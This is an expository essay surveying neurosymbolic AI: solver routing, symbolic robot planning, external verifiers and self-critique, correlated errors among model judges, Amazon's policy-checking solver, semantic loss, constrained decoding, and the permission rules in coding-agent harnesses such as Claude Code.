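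Some questions are regular enough that a fixed program can translate them. *Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (Sadhu, Velasquez and Chen, 2026) tries this on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. The router sends arithmetic to a calculator, equations to an algebra program and simple logic problems to an inference engine. Only word problems go to Phi-4-mini, a small language model.

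The router reduces each question to a sequence of word types, so "calculate 4 + 3" becomes command, number, operator, number. Four finite automata, simple machines that change state as they read the sequence, determine which category fits. A learning algorithm built them from yes-or-no classifications of sequences and 40 labelled questions. The automata classify a question in under 0.05 milliseconds.

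On 100 new questions, the router always chose the right category, and the whole system answered 98.3% correctly over three runs. An agent in which Phi-4-mini chose among the same engines scored 58.7%. Much of that gap comes from word problems, where the agent got 5% right and the router's model, with room for a long chain of thought, got 93%. Questions suited to exact engines test routing better. The system with the router answered all of them correctly, while the agent scored 95% on arithmetic, 76% on algebra and 59% on logic, because it often failed to call the engine or called it incorrectly.

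The best alternative, in which Phi-4-mini wrote Python programs, scored 72.0%. The router was 8.8 times as fast only when its word-problem answers were limited to 30 tokens, and it scored 78.0% under that limit. When it scored 98.3%, it took about two minutes per word problem and used more energy than the Python method.

Perfect routing was also easier than it sounds, because the logic questions and word problems came from separate datasets and the four categories were easy to tell apart. A handwritten classifier was just as accurate. A real user might put an equation in the middle of a paragraph about a shopping trip, which could be harder to sort. Still, the experiment does show that a small model shouldn't have to make a decision that a reliable program can make.

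### A robot that plans with symbols

A robot that uses a planner must also translate its input, because its camera supplies pixels and the planner needs symbols. *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Tufts University, compared a hybrid system with π0, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into arm movements. The simulated robot had to solve the Tower of Hanoi with blocks instead of disks.

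The hybrid learned from 50 demonstrations of single stacking moves. A logic program used the demonstrations to infer when a move is possible and what it changes. *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting* (2025), which introduced the method, gives the resulting rule for this puzzle: a piece can move onto another if both are clear and the one underneath is larger. In the Tufts system, a classical planner uses the inferred rules to find the sequence of moves, an object detector locates the blocks, and small learned networks control the arm.

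Duggan and colleagues tested two versions of π0, one given only the instruction to play the game and the other given each step of an optimal plan.

| Task | Hybrid | π0 alone | π0 with an optimal plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move | 99% | 87% | 59.6% |
| Three blocks (7 moves) | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Four blocks (15 moves) | 78% | 0% | 0% |

On three blocks, the hybrid succeeded 95% of the time and π0 34%. Errors in handling the blocks explain this gap much better than poor planning does. Giving π0 the right plan should have narrowed a gap caused by planning, but the version with the plan never finished a game. If each of seven moves succeeds independently 87% of the time, all seven succeed 38% of the time, close to π0's 34%. At 99% per move, all seven succeed 93% of the time, close to the hybrid's 95%. Duggan and colleagues also attribute most of π0's failures to imprecise movements. The three-block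 test is therefore weak evidence about symbolic planning.

The four-block test is more informative because neither system had practised it. At a success rate of 87% per move, π0 alone should have finished about 12% of games, but it finished none and appeared to repeat the movements for three blocks. The planner could apply its rules to an extra block without new training. The version of π0 that was given correct instructions failed to follow them, so its problem went beyond planning.

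The comparison was uneven in other ways. People had labelled the transitions in the hybrid's demonstrations, and the hybrid had a separately trained detector to locate the blocks. But π0 received 300 demonstrations, half of them complete three-block games. Its standard training software applied a conversion meant for a different format of movement data, although the researchers report that switching this off did not change the overall pattern.

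Nobody tested the most useful alternative, which would combine the hybrid's arm control with a language model as the planner. When GPT-5 was given the rules and pictures of the start and goal, it produced an optimal plan in 84% of 50 tests and an invalid one in the rest. Multiplying 84% by the hybrid's 95% success rate suggests that such a system might solve about 80% of three-block games. It would use far more computation than a classical planner.

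Tufts University's *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance* presents the 34% as the score of standard models of this type, but the study tested only one such model. Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, treats the study as support for Apple's puzzle experiments, though Apple's models did not have to handle physical objects. He concedes that the hybrid is purpose-built. That may be an advantage for a factory task with fixed rules, since training the hybrid took 34 minutes and about an eightieth of the energy used to adapt π0.

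*NS-VLA* (2026) provides better evidence from physical robots. Its system turns each instruction into a plan of basic actions and passes the current step to a learned controller. It completed 60% of 100 trials with a real robot arm, while a purely learned system completed 40%.

### Catching a bad translation

The simplest safeguard is to translate a problem several times and take a vote, as LINC does. As with MAKER, voting corrects random slips but not consistent mistakes. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *CPUNeSy*, work out the limit. Suppose that on a share β of questions the model tends to make the same mistake every time. On the rest, each translation independently leads to the right answer with a probability of at least ½ + δ. With k translations and a majority vote, the probability of giving a wrong answer is at most

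β + e^(−2kδ²).

If δ is 0.3, the second term falls from about 0.17 with 10 translations to 0.0001 with 50. The first term never shrinks, no matter how many translations the model produces. For example, a model that consistently interprets "left" from the residents' point of view will get the three-house puzzle wrong every time.

Another safeguard is back-translation, in which a model translates the formula back into English and a person or a second model compares the result with the original. "Peter lives directly to the right of the spaghetti eater" would expose the reversed clue. But a model that still interpreted left and right from the viewpoint of someone inside the houses would translate the wrong formula back into "directly to the left", which would match the original. A separate model may help if it doesn't misread the clue in the same way.

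Li and colleagues built a system, CPUNeSy, that checks facts before a solver can use them and abstains when the checks fail. It also restricts which facts the language model can supply. For example, if the rules make someone liable when there is a contract and a breach, the model can submit the contract and the breach as facts, but only the solver can derive the liability. The system translates each question twice and normally answers only if the two results agree.

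On 240 legal questions that required two to four steps, the best method without a solver scored 87.9%, and a solver with no extra checks scored 98.8%. The extra checks made the full system more cautious but did not raise its score. It scored 97.1% because it declined to answer seven questions, and it gave no wrong answers.

Contracts were harder. Li and colleagues took cases where two translations by a DeepSeek model agreed, then had a language model recheck the facts against the text. The recheck blocked 63 of 252 wrong answers, so three quarters still got through, and it also blocked 51 correct ones. With another model, Seed, it blocked only 8 of 128 wrong answers and 14 correct ones. Whether the recheck is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than a missing one.

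Abstention works better when another method can answer the remaining questions. On a set of medical calculations, the system answered 66.6% of the questions with DeepSeek and got 95.2% of those right. When Li and colleagues sent the rest to the same model without the checks, overall accuracy reached 90.4%, compared with 85.5% for the unchecked model alone. A hospital would need to clearly separate the answers that had passed the checks from those that had not.

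Neither these safeguards nor any logic engine can prove that a translation is right. An engine can prove that a conclusion follows from a formula, or that two formulas are equivalent. To prove that a formula matches an English sentence, it would need a formal statement of the sentence's meaning, and producing that statement is the same translation problem. Sun and Meel could check their model's formulas only because the puzzles had started out as formulas. Li and colleagues warn that a model can misread a contract or a clinical note even when every later inference passes verification.

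People can reduce this risk by doing part of the translation in advance. For the medical calculations, the formulas were already in 55 verified calculators, so the model only had to choose the inputs from a patient's record. Experts can check a calculator once and reuse it for thousands of patients, but somebody still has to check that each patient's inputs are correct.

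## Checking a model's answers and plans with an external verifier

In a solver pipeline, the language model translates the problem and another program searches for the answer. Alternatively, the model can search for the answer and a verifier can check it. This works best when answers are easier to check than to find.

A program can check a completed Sudoku by confirming that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains every digit once and that the starting digits are unchanged. Completing the grid can take a lot of trial and error. On larger versions of the puzzle, checking time grows in proportion to the number of cells, but no known method solves every grid in polynomial time. Facts are different, because checking a stranger's birthday requires the same record as finding it. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 language models as verifiers and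 found that filtering answers through a verifier helped more with Sudoku, logic and mathematics than with questions that depend on knowledge.

### What a sound verifier guarantees

Suppose a model keeps producing answers until a verifier accepts one. Each attempt is correct with probability s. The verifier accepts a correct answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. The share of accepted answers that are correct is then

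st / (st + (1 − s)f).

Lu and colleagues call the difference between this share and s the verifier gain. The table shows the share when t is 90%.

| Wrong answers that the verifier accepts | Model correct 30% of the time | Model correct 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 66% | 19% |
| 1% | 97% | 83% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

Every answer a sound verifier accepts meets the specification, however poor the model is and however it arrived at the answer. If the verifier makes even a few mistakes, whether an accepted answer is correct still depends on the model, and the verifier will accept many wrong answers from a weak model.

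A sound verifier does not guarantee an answer. A model that is correct 5% of the time needs 20 attempts on average to produce a correct answer, if the attempts are independent. A model that never finds a correct answer will use up all its attempts and return nothing.

### Propose, test and try again

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, turned this idea into a general design called LLM-Modulo. It works as follows:

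1. The language model receives a problem and proposes a plan.
2. Translation modules, which may also be language models, convert the plan into the form that each critic needs.
3. Hard critics check correctness, for example whether every action is possible when its turn comes and whether the plan stays within its budget. Soft critics judge matters such as style and may be language models.
4. If every hard critic accepts the plan, the system returns it.
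5. Otherwise, a controller combines the objections into a new prompt. The feedback can be as brief as "try again", or it can list every error and suggest repairs.
6. The model proposes another plan, and the loop repeats until a plan passes or the system reaches its limit.

People help to write the rules for each type of problem and to clarify what a particular user wants, but they stay out of the loop itself. Someone who keeps prompting a model until its plan is right may be supplying the reasoning without noticing. (Kambhampati and colleagues compare this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading people's reactions.)

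The hard critics make the system sound relative to the rules they use, but its completeness depends on the model eventually proposing a valid plan. In early tests, up to 15 rounds of feedback from the plan simulator VAL raised accuracy to 82% in Blocksworld, where GPT-4 had solved about a third of problems in one attempt. Accuracy reached 70% in package delivery but only about 10% in Blocksworld with misleading names, because the model seldom proposed a valid plan for VAL to accept. On a travel-planning test, the best earlier methods using GPT-3.5 Turbo had succeeded 0.7% of the time. Critics for budgets and similar constraints improved on this about sixfold within ten rounds, to only around 4%.

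These figures are now mainly of historical interest, but the design still has an advantage over a planner, which needs the whole problem in a language it can search. Each critic can check one part of a plan, and a designer can add another critic without rebuilding the rest.

### Models as their own critics

The same paper argued that language models can neither plan nor verify plans by themselves. The claim about planning no longer holds, since Gemini 3.1 Pro has matched the best classical planner on new problems.

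The second claim rested partly on a 2023 experiment with graph colouring, in which GPT-4 had to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points matched. GPT-4 was no better at checking colourings than at producing them. Asking it to criticise its own work made the results worse, because it failed to recognise some correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones. Kambhampati and colleagues argued that if a model retrieves familiar text rather than reasoning, it doesn't benefit from checking being easier in principle than producing an answer. They saw no reason to expect useful criticism unless training had included corrections as well as correct answers.

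Results from models released later in 2024 already contradicted the general claim. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro criticise and revise its own Blocksworld plans without an outside verifier, and accuracy rose from 49.8% to 89.3%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 68% to 89.5%, but the smaller Gemma 2 27B did not improve in Blocksworld. Training models to check solutions also helps, as one would expect from the 2024 argument. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that such training made even small models much better at judging their own solutions and those of another model.

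The thesis holds up only in its claim that users need an outside verifier if they want a guarantee of correctness. About one in ten of Gemini's plans was still wrong after self-criticism, and nothing indicated which ones.

Reasoning models often check their work without being asked. Lu and colleagues searched answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek's reasoning models, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A separate round of self-checking added almost nothing for the Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, probably because they had already corrected the errors they could recognise and the remaining errors were ones they tend to miss.

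Reasoning training also made the Qwen models more likely to accept their own wrong answers, though it made them better at checking models from other families. In general, verifiers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose answers resembled their own. The study tested only open models with at most 72 billion parameters, so the sizes of these effects may differ in today's strongest systems.

### Shared blind spots

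If a model is poor at catching its own errors, another model could check its output. Developers already widely use language models this way, but different models make many of the same mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third for random wrong choices. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers to grade another's. The judge marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake, so its scores for weaker models were too high. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models become more capable.

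Recent models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses, and each was right 91–93% of the time. If two judges each erred independently on 8% of the pairs, both would be wrong on 0.64% of them. These judges were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independence predicts, or on about 5% of the pairs. So when one judge was wrong, a given other judge was also wrong about 60% of the time.

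A standard formula converts this overlap into a number of independent judges. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With a correlation of 0.56, the three judges provided as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from smaller open models, with a correlation of 0.21, provided as much as about 3.5 independent judges. A majority vote of the three strong judges was right 93.3% of the time, barely more than one judge alone. On a second dataset, about response safety, the judges averaged 71% individually, but their majority vote scored 68%.

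Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the reference answers, which would exaggerate the correlation. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a similar result from comparing language models with decision models, a cheaper kind of learned judge. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The paper lists disagreement among human raters as one possible cause. Others include similar training and an overly literal reading of the instructions.

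A program such as VAL does not share these blind spots, because it was not trained on the text that made the error plausible. But if a language model wrote the program's rules, or translates each answer into a form the program can check, the same misunderstanding can affect both the answer and the check.

### A leave policy as logical rules

Amazon sells a verifier of this kind, called Automated Reasoning checks, to companies whose chatbots answer questions about company policies. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes the verifier's two parts in detail.

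The first part splits a policy document into passages, and a language model translates each into variables and logical rules for a solver. The model repairs badly formed rules, as in Logic-LM. The system then merges variables that mean the same thing. Experts can review the rules in a structured form of English and test them on sample questions.

The second part checks an answer:

1. Several language models separately translate the question and answer into premises and claims, using the policy's variables.
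2. A solver tests whether the translations are logically equivalent. By default, all three must agree.
3. The solver tests each claim against the rules and the premises.

A claim is *valid* if it follows from the premises and rules, and *invalid* if its opposite does. It is *satisfiable* if neither the claim nor its opposite follows, so it could be true or false. The verdict is *impossible* if the premises contradict the rules, and *ambiguous* if the translations disagree.

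AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, a guide from Amazon's cloud computing division, gives an example about parental leave. Its rule is

(isFullTime ∧ tenureMonths > 12) ⇒ eligibleForParentalLeave.

An employee tells the chatbot that she works full-time and has been with the company for 18 months, and it replies that she can take parental leave. The premises become isFullTime = true and tenureMonths = 18, and the claim becomes eligibleForParentalLeave = true. To test the claim, the solver searches for a case in which the rule and the premises hold but the claim is false. Because 18 is more than 12, the rule makes her eligible. No such case exists, so the claim is valid.

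The rule specifies who is eligible but doesn't exclude anyone else. A company would probably also intend a second rule, that nobody else is eligible. The table shows how much difference the second rule makes.

| What the employee says | Chatbot's answer | Verdict with the first rule | Verdict with both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time, 18 months | Eligible | Valid | Valid |
| Full-time, 18 months | Not eligible | Invalid | Invalid |
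| Full-time, 8 months | Eligible | Satisfiable | Invalid |
| Full-time, 8 months | Not eligible | Satisfiable | Valid |
| 18 months, hours not stated | Eligible | Satisfiable | Satisfiable |

With only the first rule, the system can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one for the employee with eight months' service. The verdict in the last row is useful even with both rules, because it shows that the chatbot should have asked about her hours.

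Translation can still go wrong. AWS warns that "2 years" may become tenureMonths = 2 instead of 24, which would make the system reject a correct answer. Accepting a wrong answer is worse. If an employee has worked for 18 weeks and every model writes tenureMonths = 18, the system will approve leave that the policy doesn't allow. AWS recommends describing each variable in detail, including its units.

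The system also checks only what its variables can express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who says he can submit his homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. If no variable records whether a note is fake, the system may find the statement valid. It should list the part of the statement it didn't translate, but it only reports its findings, so the company's own software has to decide whether to block the answer.

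When the translation is right, the solver can catch errors that are very hard to see. In one of An and colleagues' examples, a senior with $35.40 wants to visit a park in the low season, and a chatbot says the money isn't enough. With the senior discount, admission costs $35.75 including tax. But the policy also lets visitors buy credits at a reduced price, and the solver found a combination of credits and cash that costs $35.34. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both accepted the chatbot's wrong answer.

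### What "up to 99%" measures

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". The launch post, AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), repeats the number without defining the measure. A customer could easily take this to mean that the system recognises 99 of every 100 correct answers.

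The technical paper supports a much narrower claim. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) posted its first version three months after the launch, reporting "soundness" above 99%. An and colleagues define this as

1 − (wrong answers approved / all answers checked).

Soundness here is a measured rate, not a logical guarantee. The solver's own step is logically sound, but the rate also includes errors in translating the policy and the answers. The test checked 563 answers to questions about policy documents three times each, and two thirds of the answers were correct. Nobody had reviewed the rules that the system extracted from the documents. The table compares the results with those of the earlier prover pipeline (LINC) and of language models acting as judges.

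| Method | Wrong answers approved | "Soundness" | Correct answers approved | Approvals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's system, three translations agree | 10 | 99.4% | 14.9% | 94.4% |
| Amazon's system, one translation | 27 | 98.4% | 28.0% | 92.2% |
| LINC | 1 | 99.9% | 6.6% | 98.7% |
| Three language model judges agree | 30 | 98.2% | 32.4% | 92.4% |
| One judge with extended reasoning | 49 | 97.1% | 55.0% | 92.7% |
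| Approving nothing | 0 | 100% | 0% | – |

Amazon's system scored 99.4% largely because it approved so few answers. It approved only about 15 of every 100 correct answers, and about one in 18 of its approvals was wrong. Its ordinary accuracy, the share of answers it correctly classified as valid or not, was 42.4%.

An and colleagues defend their measure on the practical ground that a company with thousands of conversations a day wants to know how often its chatbot will make a promise that the policy doesn't support. On that measure the system does better than the learned judges, with a third as many wrong approvals as three judges who agree. But a customer who has received an approved answer wants to know how likely it is to be right, and there the system beats a single reasoning judge by less than two percentage points. That judge also approved almost four times as many correct answers.

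In a case study of an airline's refund policy, several hours of expert work reviewing the extracted rules raised the share of correct answers approved from 25% to 45.5% and reduced the number of wrong answers approved from two to none. The test contained only 18 wrong answers, so a system that approved 10% of such answers would have a 15% chance of approving none. The review exposed a conflict between two rules. One gave no refund to passengers who missed a flight that operated, and the other gave a refund to passengers who were denied boarding. Someone denied boarding on a flight that operated met both conditions, so the system judged the case impossible.

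The system can also return rejected answers to the chatbot with the solver's findings, much as LLM-Modulo does. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. The rest would need more information, better rules or a person. Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average.

### Rules that are too weak or too strict

The one-way leave rule is weaker than the policy it represents. When a company uses rules to block bad answers or unsafe software, rules that are too weak let violations through, while overly strict ones reject acceptable cases. A verifier can therefore be safe with an imperfect specification, as long as the specification is at least as strict as what people intended.

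Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, use this difference to choose among translations. One of their examples is the policy that all requests to a payment service must be authenticated. A language model might offer four versions:

- Client and server both prove their identity with certificates, and the client has a signed token for payments.
- Both present certificates, and the request comes from an approved internet address.
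- Both present certificates.
- The client has any valid credentials.

A solver arranges these versions by strictness. The first two each imply the third, which implies the fourth. The search starts from a strict version that satisfies the policy and moves towards weaker ones. At each step, a language model judges whether the extra cases the weaker version allows would still satisfy the policy. If the company requires proof that a client may make payments, the search stops at the first version, because certificates only prove identity. Violations get through only if the model wrongly approves a step, since wrongly rejecting one leaves the company with a stricter rule than it needed.

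On 20 security properties that experts judged, this method never chose an unsafe rule, meaning one that was too weak, while a majority vote among translations did so in 25% of cases. The ordering matters, because when the same model was asked about each version separately, it also chose an unsafe rule in 25% of cases and rejected every version in another 30%. Twenty cases are too few to show that the method is always safe, and Acar and Goldweber found at least three unsafe choices among 152 further statements.

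### Work that is only partly checkable

Most open-ended questions have no specification. Nobody can write a formula for whether a letter is tactful or a business plan is wise. LLM-Modulo leaves such questions to soft critics, which offer no guarantee. A designer can still use a formal check for some parts of a document and a learned check for the rest.

Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, tried this with HAIMEDA, a system that helps a German expert witness write damage reports on medical devices. The reports are confidential, so the whole system runs on a local computer. Its language model has 8 billion parameters, and Sigloch and Benzmüller adapted it using 899 earlier reports.

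Before the model writes a section, a logic program checks that it has enough information. For a description of damage, for example, the program requires either the device's type, category and serial number, or its category, a description of the damage and the party involved. After the model writes the section, the system checks it against the source material. It uses fixed patterns to compare dates, numbers and identifiers. For whole statements, it mainly uses a small neural network to measure how similar they are in meaning to the source.

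Sigloch and Benzmüller tested each check 100 times on reports they had altered by inserting false details or removing important ones.

| What the system checks | False content detected | Missing content detected |
|---|---|---|
| Required information, before writing | – | 100% |
| Dates, numbers and identifiers | 83% | 90% |
| Phrases | 76% | 90% |
| Whole statements | 72% | 65% |

The checks caught every error only where the requirements were already formal. Comparing two dates is exact, but a fixed pattern first has to recognise the date in the text, so the check missed 17% of the false details. The check for free text is learned, and it missed more than a quarter of the invented statements. If a report contained five invented statements and the system caught each independently, it would catch all five only 19% of the time. These rates don't measure how often the checks flagged correct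 text.

The expert spent 30% less time per report on the three reports written with HAIMEDA than on the three written without it. Writing time fell by half and research time by a third, but the final review took twice as long. These figures are only a rough indication because they come from one expert and six reports. The study did not test how much each check contributed or measure whether the expert became too ready to accept what the system wrote.

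## Rules built into training, generation and surrounding software

A solver or verifier is a separate program that does part of the work. Designers can also build explicit rules into a model's training, its choice of each token, or the ordinary software that connects it to files and users.

### A penalty for breaking a rule

To teach a network a rule, researchers usually add a penalty to the loss that training reduces. One well-known penalty is the semantic loss, which computer scientists at the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed in 2017. Suppose a network estimates the probabilities p₁ to pₙ that each of n statements is true. For a rule α, the semantic loss is

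L(α, p) = −log Σ_(x satisfies α) [ Π_(i true in x) pᵢ × Π_(i false in x) (1 − pᵢ) ].

Each x is one way of making the statements true or false. The products give its probability if the statements are independent, and the sum is the total probability that the rule holds. If the rule is that exactly one of three options is true, that total is

p₁(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃) + (1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₃) + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)p₃.

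If a network gives the options probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, the total is 0.288 + 0.108 + 0.008 = 0.404, and the loss is −log 0.404, or about 0.91. If training lowers the second probability to 0.1, the total rises to 0.684 and the loss falls to 0.38. The formula doesn't use the correct answer, so it can also train the network on unlabelled examples. For the same reason, the loss is zero whenever the network gives one option a probability of 1 and the others 0, even if that option is wrong.

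The penalty makes the network more likely to follow the rule but doesn't guarantee it, because training reduces a weighted sum of the semantic loss and the ordinary prediction loss. Suppose somebody mistakenly labels two of the three options as true, and the semantic loss has weight 0.1. The combined loss is then lowest when the network gives one of these options a probability of 100% and the other about 91%, so its output breaks the rule most of the time. As with any rule used only in training, nothing checks the network's later output.

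Building the rule into the network's structure is safer. A standard final layer, softmax, makes the probabilities of the three options add up to one, and the system can then pick exactly one. Chiatti and colleagues give examples from physics, such as networks whose structure forces their predictions to conserve energy. These guarantees help only when the assumption behind them is true, so a network that must conserve energy will be wrong about a pendulum slowed by friction.

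Tran and colleagues argue that developers should control a model's loss function or architecture rather than correct its behaviour case by case afterwards, at great cost. They hope to give training "certain logical guarantees". Changing the architecture can provide such a guarantee, which a change to the loss generally can't.

### Logic that a network can learn from

Logic Tensor Networks give every statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1 and replace logical words with arithmetic. One common formula for "if A then B" is 1 − a + ab, where a and b are the degrees of truth of A and B. If a network rates an animal 0.9 as a cat and 0.6 as a mammal, the rule that every cat is a mammal holds to degree 0.64 for that animal. Training can increase this degree by raising the rating for "mammal". It can also lower the rating for "cat" to 0.5, which increases the degree to 0.8 without improving the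 rating for "mammal".

DeepProbLog combines a neural network with a logic program that keeps running after training. To add two handwritten digits, the network estimates the probability of each possible digit, and the program supplies the rule of addition. The probability that the total is 3 is the sum of the probabilities of 0 + 3, 1 + 2, 2 + 1 and 3 + 0. Because the program always adds correctly, any error in the total comes from the network misreading a digit. Training on the totals alone can teach the network to recognise the digits.

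These methods are hard to scale to language models. Two digits have only 100 combinations, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ strings of 20 tokens, and the probability of each token depends on all the tokens before it. Organising the sum efficiently helps with some rules. A deeper difficulty is that most rules people care about concern meaning. Penalising a model for recommending a drug to a patient who is allergic to it requires a way to determine whether a paragraph recommends the drug, usually another learned model that makes its own errors. Chiatti and colleagues accept that scalability remains a central open problem for neurosymbolic designs, especially in complex real-world use.

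### Removing tokens that break a grammar

Constrained decoding applies a rule while the model is generating. The rule is usually a grammar, a formal description of the permitted outputs, such as forms with fixed fields. Before each token, a program works out which tokens could still lead to a permitted output. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one.

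Rules on a model's output work very well for controlling its format. A November 2026 column in Infobae recalls that OpenAI wanted a model to answer in an exact format every time. Training alone got it to 93% on the company's 2024 test, and a hard rule on the output brought it to 100%.

But output can follow the required format and still be false. Suppose a hospital's software requires a drug name followed by a dose in whole milligrams, and a doctor has prescribed 50. A grammar for that format rules out "fifty" and "two tablets" but permits 500. In the solver pipelines, constrained decoding could have prevented GPT-4's syntax errors, but not the missing premise that Harry is a person. The output can also be incomplete if the model reaches its length limit before finishing.

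Constrained decoding can also change which of the permitted answers is more likely. Suppose a pharmacist's program asks a model whether a drug is safe in pregnancy and permits only "Safe" and "Not safe". Without the constraint, the model would answer "Not enough information" 60% of the time, "Safe" 30% and "Not safe" 10%. With the constraint, it still begins with "Not" 70% of the time, because the grammar permits that word, but the next word has to be "safe". The model therefore answers "Not safe" 70% of the time.

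| Answer | Model without a grammar | Share among permitted answers | With constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 30% | 75% | 30% |
| Not safe | 10% | 25% | 70% |
| Not enough information | 60% | – | – |

The model gave "Safe" three times the probability of "Not safe", but the program will usually print "Not safe". This happens because the program removes forbidden tokens one at a time, without accounting for how likely the model is to finish a permitted answer from each starting word. Generating whole answers and discarding the forbidden ones would keep the right proportions. That would take 2.5 attempts on average here, but it becomes impractical when permitted answers are rare. In this case it is better to add "Not enough information" to the grammar, because a grammar with no option to abstain forces the model to guess.

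### The program around a coding agent

A language model can't run a test or change a file by itself. In a coding agent, an ordinary program does this for it. Developers call this program a harness or scaffold. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, compared the source code of eleven harnesses and define an agent as a model plus its harness. Ozaki, in *Reading the Design Space of a Production AI Agent*, follows a request to fix a failing test through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In outline:

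1. The program assembles the model's input from the request, the earlier conversation, the project's instructions and a list of available tools.
2. If the input is too long, the program shortens it, starting with cheap methods such as trimming old tool results. As a last resort, a model writes a summary.
3. The model asks to run the test.
4. The program compares this request with its permission rules.
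5. If the rules allow it, the program runs the test and adds the error report to the conversation.
6. The loop starts again. The model may now ask to read a file, edit it and repeat the test. The loop normally ends when the model replies with text and asks for no tool.

The permission rules are the part most like a verifier. A rule that forbids an action overrides any rule that allows it, and when an action is blocked, the model receives the reason so that it can try something else. Instructions in the prompt are much weaker. In Infobae's example of an assistant that handles returns, a prompt telling it never to refund more than $500 will sometimes fail, but a limit in the payment program will not, however the model behaves. The limit only checks the amount, so it doesn't determine whether a customer deserves a refund of $400.

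Explicit rules in a harness can have gaps too. Ozaki cites a security audit that found Claude Code skipped its individual checks on commands with more than 50 parts, because analysing them took too long, and showed the user one general request for approval instead. Users approve 93% of such requests, so this is a weak substitute for the individual checks. In one of Claude Code's modes, a language model judges whether an action is safe, which makes that part of the permission system learned rather than explicit.

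### Is Claude Code neurosymbolic?

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, more than 500,000 lines in about 1,900 files. The following month, Marcus argued in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that Claude Code was that advance and that its source code showed why. He pointed to print.ts, a 3,167-line file that he described as the program's kernel. It contains 486 branch points, where the program chooses between alternatives, with conditions nested up to 12 levels deep. Marcus considers this classical symbolic AI. He concludes that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling, and that investors should take note.

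A widely quoted figure seems to support him, but it describes only the composition of the software around the model. VILA-Lab's *Dive into Claude Code*, the project page for an academic study of the same name by Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), classifies 98.4% of the code as deterministic infrastructure and only 1.6% as "AI decision logic". Greyling, in *98% of Claude Code Is Not AI*, points out that the percentage comes from a community analysis of the code, and Ozaki notes that it is based on line counts, not on how much each part contributes to the result. It also leaves out the model, whose billions of parameters were not in the published files.

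Liu and colleagues read the code differently from Marcus. They describe the core as a simple loop that calls the model, runs tools and repeats, with most of the code in the systems around it. Greyling's summary places this loop in query.ts, not in the file that Marcus calls the kernel, and stresses that the program has no explicit planner or decision tree for the task. The project page summarises the division of labour as "Model reasons; harness enforces." In the example of the failing test, the harness controls whether the model may edit a file, but the model has to find the bug.

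Claude Code mostly leaves planning to the model, but a harness could do more of the reasoning. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) describes agents that write out a formal plan or call a classical planner. In such agents, the harness would supply part of the solution.

Claude Code's creator, Boris Cherny, has described the software in similar terms. In Every's *How to Use Claude Code Like the People Who Built It*, he says that the model is good at searching with ordinary commands, and that the search tool exists to display results more clearly and apply permissions. According to Infobae, his team deletes unnecessary code and instructions with each new model, and nearly everything left apart from the visual interface is security, permissions and automatic checks. The AI Corner's *Anthropic Deleted 80% of Claude Code's Prompt. It Got Smarter* quotes him as saying that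 much of the old prompt corrected behaviour that Opus 5 gets right without it. Cherny works for the company that sells the model, but his team would struggle to keep deleting rules if the software's intelligence came from them.

Marcus is right about the label, because Claude Code's permission rules can reject what the model proposes at runtime, so the system goes beyond learning even under the narrower definition used here. Its tools also include compilers and test programs, which follow exact rules. But his explanation of why Claude Code works so well doesn't follow from its source code, because nobody can tell from reading a program how well the agent would do without it.

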